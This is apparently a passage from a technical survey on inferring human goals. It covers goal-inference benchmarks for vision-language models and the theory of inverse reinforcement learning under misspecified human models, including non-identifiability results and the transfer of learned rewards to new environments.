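Recipes and planners need a description of the scene, whereas a vision-language model can turn a video directly into a sentence. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, tested how well such models infer what someone wearing smart glasses wants from a digital assistant. Their benchmark, WAGIBench, has 3,477 recordings of 348 people following scripts. In one script, the wearer puts something in a recycling bin and wants to know whether another item in front of them can be recycled too. The scripts provide a correct answer for the wearer's goal, which ordinary recordings lack.

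When the models had to choose among four similar goals, the best scored 84% and people scored 93%. Writing the goal from scratch was much harder. Over the whole dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the right option 88% of the time but averaged only 0.55 when it wrote its own answer, on a scale where 1 means very relevant and 0.5 borderline. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 72% and 0.25 on the same two tasks. Having a list of options evidently helps the models a lot, as having a list of candidate goals did in the corridor. The human score of 93% is also for multiple choice, so it can't be fairly compared with the 0.55.

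All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and larger ones did better within each family, so current models may well score higher. Other features of the test make it easier than everyday use. The researchers recorded 264 hours of video, kept 155 after quality checks, and then cut everything outside the script, which left 29 hours. In everyday use, an assistant in smart glasses would have to find the relevant half-minute itself. It would also have to recognise when the wearer wants no help, which WAGIBench doesn't test because every recording has a goal for the assistant.

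### Reading intent from screens

Screen recordings capture exact actions but also many wasted steps. *FC-MIR* (2025) notes that earlier data mostly show people completing a single task.

Cohen and colleagues wanted a model small enough to run on a phone, so that recordings of what the user did could stay on the device. Small models did badly when given a whole sequence of screenshots at once, so the researchers split the job in two. One model summarises each step, using the screenshot, the action, and the steps just before and after. A second model reads all the summaries and writes one sentence about what the user wanted.

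Both models tended to make things up. When asked for detailed summaries, the first model speculated about the user's intent, so the researchers gave it a separate field for speculation and discarded that field. The second model learned to invent details because its training answers contained facts missing from the summaries, such as a travel date. The researchers removed those facts from the training answers.

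They scored the results fact by fact. If the user wanted a flight, to Los Angeles, on Friday, and the model writes "the cheapest flight to Los Angeles", two of the model's three facts are right and it has found two of the user's three. On websites, the two-stage method let a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, outscore the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which reasoned through the whole sequence at once. On phone apps, the two models scored about the same. Google has since replaced both, so the result is better evidence for the method than for what small models can do now.

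People don't always succeed at this task either. In *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024), people's descriptions fully matched the task the user was given in 80% of web recordings and 76% of phone recordings. On the phone recordings, two people's descriptions matched each other 94% of the time. So observers can agree and still miss part of the goal, because the recording doesn't show it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a user who is told to delete all emails from a certain sender but finds none, so the recording shows only a search.

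### Descriptions and behaviour

A fluent sentence about a goal is weak evidence that a machine could pursue it. "Sorting eggs by colour into two cartons" accurately describes the egg video but doesn't specify which carton the brown eggs should go in if someone swaps the cartons. A program has to refer to each carton by its position, its label or something else, so an engineer can swap the cartons, run the program and see where the brown eggs go. With a model like π0.5, an engineer can change "brown" to "white" in the text for the next step and check whether the arm goes to a different egg.

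Zandonati and colleagues tested both RIR's task descriptions and its behaviour on a real robot arm. People demonstrated four sorting and tidying tasks by remote control, each taking two to four minutes. After one demonstration, RIR produced a correct program in 75% of trials (three of the four tasks), but its plans achieved the goal in only 42% of new scenes. At least a third of its attempts therefore failed despite a correct program, which the researchers attribute to the planner's difficulties with cluttered tables.

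With three demonstrations, success rose to 57% while the share of correct programs stayed at 75%. The additional recordings improved details that were not reflected in a right-or-wrong judgement, such as which objects a program selected. Without the planner's scores, the vision-language model never named the task correctly, but its plans succeeded 10% of the time by luck. These figures are for plans in reconstructed scenes. When the arm carried out the plans, it also missed or dropped objects.

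None of these tasks tests whether the machine knows why someone wants the objects sorted. RIR could write a program that puts brown eggs in the carton with the café's label, but nothing in that program would make the robot stop once the café says any eggs will do.

RIR also can't infer a task that the demonstrator never completed. If someone carries a mug to the coaster, hesitates and puts it down somewhere else, RIR gives "put the mug on the coaster" a probability of zero. It can infer the task if the person first puts the mug in the wrong place and then moves it to the coaster, because the recording ends in success. The eighteen-month-olds in Meltzoff's experiment, by contrast, worked out what the adult was attempting from failures alone.

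## Allowing for human error and false belief

To infer a goal from a failed attempt, an observer needs some idea of how the attempt could have failed. RIR does not allow for failure, and the corridor formula allows only for random slips. Both are behavioural models. Every method of inferring goals relies on such a model, because actions are evidence of a goal only under some assumption about how goals lead to actions. Even a correct model can leave several goals possible, but a wrong model can be worse because it can make the machine highly confident in a wrong goal.

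### A false belief in the corridor

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the person has the tea and the coffee swapped in mind, perhaps because somebody moved the drinks overnight. A coffee drinker with this belief walks left. The machine now has to infer the goal g and the belief b together:

P(g, b | a) ∝ P(g) P(b) Π P(aₜ | b, g)

The actions depend on where the person believes the drinks are, which may not be where they are. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a more general version in which beliefs can change at every step, though it then simplifies the calculation by assuming that people know the true state. After two steps right at β = 1, the corridor has four hypotheses:

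| The person wants | The person believes the drinks are | Prior | Probability of the steps | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| coffee | where they are | 0.40 | 0.776 | 0.786 |
| coffee | swapped | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| tea | where they are | 0.40 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| tea | swapped | 0.10 | 0.776 | 0.196 |

The two coffee rows give coffee a total probability of 0.789, allowing for rounding. A machine that ignores false beliefs gives it 0.982. That implies an error about one time in 55, but the machine is actually wrong about one time in five, so it is less likely to ask when it should. If the drinks were moved while nearly everyone was out, and 90% of people now have the two locations the wrong way round, the correct probability of coffee is only 0.114, but the machine that ignores false beliefs still gives 0.982.

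A third step right raises the first machine's figure to 0.998, but the correct figure, which allows for the 20% chance of a swap, only rises to 0.799. More steps can never raise it above 0.8, because a tea drinker who has the drinks' positions mixed up takes the same steps as a well-informed coffee drinker. The machine could learn more from what the person saw earlier, or from whether they turn round on finding coffee at +3.

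A person searching a home gives more clues about their goals and beliefs than a person in a corridor. *MMToM-QA* (2024), the benchmark of apartment videos, poses questions about a person's goal given their belief, or their belief given their goal. Someone who hasn't found what they want but doesn't go back to a container they passed probably doesn't think it is in there. If the container holds an apple, they either don't want an apple or don't know it's there.

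### Misjudging what an action will do

A person can also know where everything is and be wrong about how it behaves. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model this as a false belief about the dynamics. IRL usually takes the dynamics P as known and searches for the reward r. This method first gives people tasks with a known r and searches for the P that would make their actions nearly optimal. That P represents what the people expect their actions to do, and the machine can use it to interpret their actions when it doesn't know the goal.

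Observing one task isn't enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. If somebody only walks to the coffee, their steps fit the absurd belief that every step in any direction leads straight to coffee. The researchers therefore used several tasks with different targets. In some tests they also assumed that, for any result people expected from an action, some available action could really have produced it.

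The researchers tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, here at one of nine possible sites. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with help from the machine and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. To model the players' beliefs, they tried 100 random settings of the game's physics, such as engine power and game speed, and looked for those that best explained the key presses. Game speed mattered most. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and so as if gravity were weaker, and they often crashed.

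In the assisted rounds, the machine could help without being given the landing site. For each key press, it computed where the lander would have gone next in the slower game the player seemed to have in mind, then chose the thruster that would bring the real lander closest to that state. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also changed what they were doing more often, making 84 actions a minute instead of 18. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" did not change significantly.

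These results show that the model is useful, but they are weaker evidence that the players held false beliefs. The help also made the lander move 30% more slowly on average, which would benefit a player who understood the physics but couldn't react in time. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the true dynamics and plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The distinction doesn't matter for landing the craft, but it would if a machine had to decide whether to explain the physics or slow the game down.

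The study also inferred only where the player wanted the lander to go next, not a whole reward function. To test whether IRL could recover a whole reward function, the researchers used a simulated person on a grid of 49 squares whose controls were scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Ordinary IRL, which assumed that the person knew the controls, learned the wrong rewards. IRL that used the person's beliefs about the controls, learned from earlier tasks, recovered accurate rewards. Learning the rewards and the beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

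### Impatience, risk and locked doors

People also depart from the standard models without holding any false belief. Suppose someone can have a biscuit worth 6 or, three steps further on, a lunch worth 10, but not both. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by a number γ for every step of delay. The ratio between the discounted values of the biscuit and the lunch is then the same at every distance, so the person has no reason to change their mind on the way. Behavioural studies suggest that people choose more in line with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls roughly as 1/(1 + t) for a delay of t steps. Four steps from the biscuit, the biscuit is worth 6/5 = 1.2 and the lunch 10/8 = 1.25, so the person heads for the lunch. One step later the values are 1.5 and 1.43, and the person switches to the biscuit.

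A learner that assumes a fixed γ close to 1 will infer that this person prefers biscuits, though they would have chosen lunch that morning. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes several attempts to build more realistic models. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) analysed IRL for people who discount approximately hyperbolically. Their method uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's biases and preferences together.

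Some people don't look far enough ahead. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a simulated person in a grid with one reward nearby and another further away. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so they notice only the near reward and go there. A learner that assumes they considered both rewards will conclude that the near one is worth about as much as the far one, or more. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model of the person harmed the learner's estimates of the rewards far more than the irrationality itself did.

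Some kinds of irrationality even help a learner that models them correctly. In the wet-floor example, if a person always takes the dry route, the learner can infer only that they dislike wet floors, but if they take it 73% of the time, the learner can also estimate how strong that dislike is.

Attitudes to risk can mislead a learner in a similar way. Suppose one road always takes 10 minutes, while another takes 5 minutes nine times out of ten and 45 minutes otherwise, for an average of 9. A driver who hates being late takes the first. A learner that assumes drivers care only about the average must explain the choice by something else, such as the scenery. If the next trip offers the same travel times but equal scenery, the learner will pick the riskier road. Singh and colleagues (2018) extended IRL to people with different attitudes to risk.

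The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose somebody locks the door to the dry route on 80 days out of 100, and the person takes the dry route on each of the other 20. If the machine's model treats both routes as always open, the maximum entropy formula fits the 20 dry trips and 80 wet ones with a penalty of ln(20/80), or about −1.39, per wet metre. The negative penalty wrongly implies that the person likes wet floors. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies such errors and, according to Skalse and Abate, shows that their consequences are catastrophic in some cases.

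### Why behaviour alone is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a machine can't learn a person's goals and errors together from behaviour, however much it observes, unless someone specifies the errors in advance. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. Even if the machine knows the person's policy π perfectly, it still has to find the right pair (p, R) among those that satisfy p(R) = π.

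For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed policy. In the corridor, the following pairs all explain why someone walks right:

| The person's goal | The person's planning | What a machine serving that goal would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| get coffee | sensible, with some errors | fetch coffee |
| stay away from coffee | always the reverse of sensible | keep coffee away |
| nothing | acts this way whatever the goal | anything |
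| take exactly the actions they take | picks the best immediate action | leave every mistake alone |
| avoid exactly the actions they take | picks the worst immediate action | stop everything they do |

Ordinary ambiguity in IRL often shrinks when the learner sees the person in more environments. The ambiguity between these pairs need not shrink, because each pair can also explain what the person does in every other environment. Without further assumptions, any policy the machine adopts could be very bad for the person. For at least one reward function, the policy's shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and any reward function.

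When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits can be used to compute π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The last three pairs in the table need little more than π itself, so they are about as simple as an explanation that fits can be. For example, the fourth gives a reward of 1 for whatever π would do and 0 for anything else. The second pair is the first with both parts reversed, so its program is only slightly longer, and choosing the simplest pair can't show whether the person wants to get coffee or avoid it.

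The sensible explanation is probably longer than the last three, because it has to describe the person's biases. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would need thousands of such details. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. The whole result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any pair short.

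The theorem is less discouraging for practical systems than it sounds, because none of them relies on simplicity alone. Assuming that people usually choose what is better for them is enough to remove the second and last rows of the table. But it doesn't settle whether the person who takes the biscuit prefers biscuits or gave in to temptation, because the person is fairly sensible in both cases. The right way to help them depends on which explanation is correct.

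### What else a machine could use

People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The infants' expectation that people take efficient paths looks like one of these. Engineers could take such assumptions from psychology and build them in, but they would have to decide whose to use. Studies found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In other experiments, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

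A machine could also use evidence beyond the person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only four tens can beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls rather than folding, which could serve either of two opposite goals. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he has the four tens.

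If Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether she calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would work only if the quantities inside the program represented what they appeared to represent, and nobody can read a person's brain like this. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would probably reveal her goal too, but only to an observer who already assumes that she is fairly sensible. Asking her has the same limitation, because her answer is another action, and the observer has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants.

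Tasks with known goals are a more practical source of evidence. Reddy and colleagues could learn how people misjudged the lander's movement because they knew where each player was supposed to land. The method still assumes that players were trying to follow the instructions and that they make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of specifying them. They used demonstrations from many similar tasks and learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that Shah and colleagues concluded that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge of them.

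### How wrong the model can be

Since no model of human behaviour will be perfect, it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model does. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for a learner with unlimited data. They use two tests, a strict one that requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, and a weaker one that requires only the same best policies.

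A learner that assumes people always act optimally fails even the weaker test if that assumption is at all wrong. The noisy model with β passes the stricter test if only its value of β is wrong, because that just multiplies the reward by a constant. It passes the weaker test for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. The corridor example, in which a wrong β caused overconfidence, is consistent with this because the machine had seen only two steps.

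But none of the standard models can guarantee either result if the learner has the wrong discount rate or the wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that any error in either, however small, can leave the inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. This distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and is never more than 1, and Skalse and Abate call a distance of 0.5 very large. In 2023, they had thought that small errors in the discount rate or dynamics would presumably lead to similar best policies.

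For example, suppose the machine assumes a discount rate of γ = 0.90, and we add a bonus of 900 to the reward for stepping onto position +1 in the corridor and a penalty of 1,000 for stepping off it. The penalty comes one step later, so at γ = 0.90 it is worth 900 and cancels the bonus. The person's behaviour therefore fits equally well with or without this addition. But if the person's true γ is 0.91, the penalty is worth 910, and passing through +1 brings a net loss of 10, as much as ten ordinary steps. Larger bonuses and penalties would make the error as large as we like.

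A wrong model of the dynamics causes the same kind of problem. Suppose the reward is 10 for a safe egg and −90 for a broken one. If 10% of eggs break, the average reward is zero, so it has no effect on behaviour. If 11% break, the average is −1. Multiplying both rewards by 100 leaves the first average at zero but changes the second to −100.

Skalse and Abate also consider a person whose behaviour may differ from the model in any way, as long as the difference is small. The inferred reward is robust to such differences only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different behaviour. No continuous model, including the noisy ones, has this property. For example, if each step in the corridor cost 0.01 instead of 1, a coffee drinker would step right 50.5% of the time and a tea drinker 49.5%. An error of one percentage point in the observed frequency is enough to make one look like the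 other. Someone with such a weak preference might not mind getting the wrong drink, but this is still a serious error by Skalse and Abate's distance, which does not depend on the strength of preferences.

### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they start with a similar negative result. When actions vary continuously, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs only slightly from the learner's model but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This requires the person's peculiarities to fall at exactly the actions in the data, which seems unlikely in practice.

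They then assume that behaviour responds to the reward in a regular way, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't make vanilla more likely again. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × model error.

The model error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward.

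In the wet-floor example, suppose the true penalty is 1.10 per metre. The model predicts that the person takes the dry route on 75% of trips. The person is slightly absent-minded, however, and takes it on 73%. The divergence is about 0.001. If the penalty must lie between 0 and 3, c is about 0.045, and the formula limits the error in the inferred penalty to about 0.22. With unlimited trips, the machine would infer a penalty of 0.99, an error of about 0.10.

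Hong and colleagues also ran tests with simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance, and with data from 10 real people playing Lunar Lander. The real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true human. They then gave the learner a series of models of the player, ranging from near-optimal to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the landing site, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the inferred site.

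This test was fairly easy because the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing site. The mathematics also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, but in IRL several usually fit equally well. Skalse and Abate object to this assumption. They also object to the measure of error, because two reward functions can have similar numbers and still rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that log-concavity fails in some simple navigation problems, and warn that relying on their bound there could lead to very bad inferences without anyone noticing.

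The two sets of results differ mostly in how flexible the learner's reward function can be. Skalse and Abate's worst cases need one flexible enough to contain features such as the huge bonus and charge at position +1. A reward that depends only on metres walked and metres of wet floor can't contain them, so better models of people are more likely to help there. Skalse and Abate point out that this restriction helps only if it still allows the true reward. If the person avoids +1 because of a draught from the door, the machine will have to attribute the avoidance to the distance or the wet floor.

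## Carrying an inferred goal into an environment that works differently

If someone polishes the corridor floor so that people sometimes slide an extra position, a machine that has learned the reward "−1 for every step until the coffee" can replan for the new dynamics, but one that has only cloned the person's behaviour can't. However, many other reward functions explain the same walk to the coffee. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person follows one of the standard noisy models, every reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly ranks all policies in the same order in the environment where the person acted. Which of these reward functions the machine has found therefore doesn't matter until it uses that reward in another environment.

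### What one environment leaves undetermined

A machine that watches a person in only one environment can't detect a constant added to every reward if all the runs it sees last equally long. For example, if every recorded shift lasts eight hours, a packer's behaviour doesn't show whether an hour of work is better or worse than an hour off. This matters in a new job where packers may go home early. The machine also learns nothing about states the person could never reach. If the storeroom was always locked, the recordings don't show whether the packer would want a robot to go in.

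Potential shaping is harder to spot. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward from r to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount rate. This works like a loan. The person receives the potential of a state on entering it and pays it back on leaving, and γ adjusts for the delay. Over a whole trip the loans and repayments cancel out, so no route gains an advantage over another.

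For example, suppose a person can go home from a hall through door a, which leads to a courtyard, or door b, which leads to a street. The person cares only that door a is stiff, so the true rewards are 0 for door a, 1 for door b and 0 for the walk home, with no discounting. If Φ is 10 for the courtyard and 0 everywhere else, door a earns 10, door b still earns 1, and leaving the courtyard earns −10. The whole trip is still worth 0 through door a and 1 through door b. At β = 1, both reward functions predict that the person takes door b 73% of the time, so further observation in this building can't distinguish them.

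A builder then swaps the destinations, so that door a leads to the street and door b to the courtyard. Door a is still stiff, so door b is still the right choice. A machine that keeps the altered numbers will choose door a:

| | Door a | Door b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward, before and after the swap | 0 | 1 |
| Altered reward, before the swap | 10 − 10 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Altered reward, after the swap | 10 + 0 = 10 | 1 − 10 = −9 |

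The error arises because the machine attached the 10 points to using door a, although they came from arriving in the courtyard. It could instead store a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state. The 10 points would then move with the courtyard, and door b would win by 1 to 0 again. But the machine would need a reward for going through door b into the courtyard. Nobody could do that in the old building, so the demonstrations don't restrict that reward.

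### How badly a reward can transfer

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for rewards that can depend on the next state. If the new dynamics differ from the old ones in even a single state, some rewards that fit the person's behaviour are as far apart as possible in the new environment, at a distance of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale used for their results on wrong models. The same happens if only the discount rate changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

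A grid of squares with a slippery floor illustrates the result. A person who steps to the right is equally likely to land on each of three squares, the one directly to the right and the two diagonally to the right. One reward function gives 1 point for landing on any of the three. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one. On the slippery floor, a step to the right earns 1 on average under both, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. On a dry floor, the person always lands directly to the right, which earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

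A tiny change can do this much damage only because the theorem allows very large rewards, as with the bonus of 900 in the corridor. Suppose that, instead of swapping the destinations, the builder installs a faulty mechanism that sends people to the wrong place 1% of the time. With a potential of 10 for the courtyard, the machine still prefers door b, by 0.9 to 0.1. It switches to door a only if the potential exceeds 50. An engineer who knows that the real rewards are no bigger than about 1 can rule out potentials that large, and the learned reward will then still lead to the right choice after small changes in the dynamics. A complete swap does more damage, because any potential above 0.5 makes the machine choose wrongly.

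The theorem about dynamics no longer applies if rewards depend only on the current state and action. But Skalse and Abate point out that this removes less of the problem than it seems to, because the learner can still confuse r with r plus a shaping term averaged over the possible next states. The swapped doors are an example. Knowing that the true reward is simple may help more. In that example, the true reward has one nonzero value and the altered one has three, so a learner that prefers simple rewards would pick the true one.

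### Rewards that depend only on where the person is

Adversarial IRL, the variant of GAIL that tries to recover a reusable reward, handles shaping by learning two functions, g and h, and explaining the demonstrations with g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The function h can absorb any shaping, so engineers can discard it and plan with g alone. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduces the method and calls rewards "disentangled" if they remain valid when the dynamics change.

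This works only under certain conditions, which are easiest to see in the corridor. If g depends only on the state and every action has one possible outcome, g can include a shaping term only if Φ is the same for all the states the person could enter next. From position 0 the person can step to −1 or +1, so those two must have equal potentials. By the same argument, −2, 0 and +2 have equal potentials, and so do −3, −1, +1 and +3. At the end wall, a person at +3 can stay there or step back to +2, so the odd and even positions must share one potential. The machine can therefore recover the reward up to a constant.

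In a circular corridor with an even number of positions and no way of standing still, people alternate between odd and even positions. A reward of +5 at every odd position and −5 at every even one would therefore have no effect on their behaviour. If a machine that inferred this reward later works somewhere that allows standing still, it could stop at an odd position and collect 5 points at every step.

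The true reward must also depend only on the state, and the person with the stiff door violates this condition. A machine restricted to such rewards can fit the preference for door b only by making the street worth 1 more than the courtyard. After the swap, it goes through door a to reach the street, which is wrong for this person but would be right for somebody who had wanted the street. Woodward's infants, who expected the hand to follow the toy to its new place, seem to have made the same assumption. This assumption about what people want is often a good one, but watching them in one building can't confirm it.

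### Watching the same person in two environments

Observing the person after the swap would resolve the question. Let X be the courtyard and Y the street, and let r be the reward for using a door or leaving a place. If the person takes door b 73% of the time in both buildings, then at β = 1 the machine has two equations:

Before the swap: (r_b + r_Y) − (r_a + r_X) = 1

After the swap: (r_b + r_X) − (r_a + r_Y) = 1

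Adding the two equations gives r_b − r_a = 1, and subtracting them gives r_X = r_Y, so the person prefers door b and doesn't care about the place. If the person instead switches to door a 73% of the time after the swap, the right-hand side of the second equation becomes −1. Then the doors are equally good, and the street is worth 1 more than the courtyard.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reviews the general theorems. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed that demonstrations under as few as two sets of dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant, if the dynamics are different enough and the machine knows the person's policy exactly. A second building whose doors led to the same places as the first building's would add no information about the reward.

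Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) gave a way to measure whether two environments differ enough for demonstrations in both to yield a transferable reward. For each environment, they consider all the changes to the reward that would leave behaviour there unaffected. These changes form a flat space, like a line or a plane but usually with more dimensions, and the angles between two such spaces show how much they overlap. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect behaviour in either environment, so the smallest angle is always zero. If the second-smallest angle is large enough, demonstrations in both environments yield a reward that works under any dynamics. If even the largest angle is small enough, nearly the same changes leave behaviour unaffected in both environments, and a reward learned in one works well in the other. So a second environment that is very similar to the first adds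 little information, but the machine also needs less information to work there.

### Choosing the next environment to watch

Villin and colleagues let the machine choose the environment for the person's next demonstration. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change but the person's time is scarce. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily alter an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration still needs a skilled operator.

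Their method starts with a fixed set of possible dynamics. For each one, P, it calculates how strongly the person's behaviour would respond to different changes in the reward, and compares this with what the machine already knows:

g(P) = the largest value, over all changes v to the reward, of (information about v under P) / (information about v so far)

A high g(P) means that behaviour under P depends on some part of the reward that earlier demonstrations hardly tested. The machine asks for its next demonstration under the dynamics with the highest g(P). After observing many trips through the original doors, it has almost no information about whether the person cares about the doors or the places. Behaviour in the swapped building depends on this, so the method would ask for a demonstration there next. Calculating g(P) requires a rough estimate of the reward, so the method begins with a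 warm-up that cycles through all the available dynamics.

Once the warm-up is over, and provided it used no more than half of the demonstrations, the machine's expected shortfall under any dynamics P is at most roughly

C/N + bias(P),

where N is the number of demonstrations. C depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the available dynamics can reveal, but not on how many sets of dynamics there are. The bias measures how far good behaviour under P depends on aspects that none of them reveals. It is zero for the dynamics in the set. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves C/N and leaves the bias unchanged. For example, no number of trips with the storeroom locked will tell the machine how to behave in a building where the storeroom is open. Only adding different dynamics to the set could reduce the bias.

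Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, and then they measured its worst shortfall across 1,000 unseen dynamics. Each training set contained ten dynamics. Rewards transferred about equally badly between all pairs of dynamics in "uniform" sets, while in "arbitrary" sets they transferred well between some pairs and badly between others. The shortfalls below are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

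| Method | Dynamics seen | Uniform sets | Arbitrary sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice, no warm-up | several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, taking the dynamics in turn | several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, an imitation method | several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
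| IRL | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | one | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When each method learned from only one set of dynamics, cloning did better than IRL on both the uniform and the arbitrary sets. This contradicts the simple argument that a reward transfers and a policy doesn't. The door example shows how this can happen. After the swap, a clone still takes door b 73% of the time, as the person would, while a machine that plans with the altered reward nearly always takes door a. On the uniform sets, RIME did far better than single-environment IRL without learning a reward, so learning from varied dynamics mattered more there than inferring the goal. RIME had no such advantage on the arbitrary sets.

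In another test, the machine could choose among 100 small mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of different value. When it chose without the warm-up, it was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as it was after 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The machine often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. There the demonstrator wandered evenly through the open cells, which showed that none of these cells was worth more than another.

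The demonstrator in these tests was a program that moves at random when no move is better than any other. A person in a maze with no way to the goal might instead search for a gap in the walls or sit down and wait. A machine that assumed the person would move at random, as the program does, could mistake the search for a preference for being near walls.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the version with the warm-up, which did worse in the experiments. In the random environments, using a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up increased the shortfall by about 15%. Villin and colleagues think the theory is too cautious here. They also tried planning the whole sequence of environments before seeing any demonstrations. This came fairly close to active choice in the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than taking them in turn.

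The method has not yet been tested in anything like a real kitchen, only in environments small enough to solve exactly. It requires the dynamics of every candidate environment and a separate policy computed for each one. It also requires the value of β. If the assumed β is wrong, more demonstrations can't remove the resulting error. The bound on that error grows with the square of the mistake in β, so it is four times as large when β is off by 20% as when it is off by 10%.

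### Learning with the new environment in mind

Sometimes engineers can collect demonstrations in only one place but know exactly where the machine will work. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers recorded on a closed test track whose skills are needed on city streets. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward from the track data and then plan with it for the city, but any small error in solving the equations for the track then causes a proportional error in the city plan.

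Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. They prove that this cancels the direct, proportional effect of errors in the track solution, although other sampling errors remain. They report that tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory. The two-stage approach still has the practical advantage that engineers can learn the reward before they know where they will use it.

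With unlimited data the two approaches give the same answer, so solving the equations together doesn't reduce the ambiguity. Hao and colleagues handle this by assuming a fixed average reward for some reference behaviour in every state. In the doors example, we could assume that leaving any place is worth 0. This rules out the −10 for leaving the courtyard, and the machine recovers the true reward. But suppose the courtyard is cold and leaving it is really worth −2. The machine will then attach the −2 to door a. After the swap it will choose door b, which now leads into the cold and is worth 1 − 2 = −1, even though door a would be worth 0.

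The track data must also cover the situations that the machine will meet in the city, such as pedestrians crossing the road.

### Acting when several rewards still fit

If no more demonstrations are available, the machine has to choose a policy even though the remaining rewards recommend different ones. Most IRL methods pick one reward that fits and plan as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy whose worst loss is smallest:

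chosen policy = the π that minimises the largest loss of π under any reward that fits

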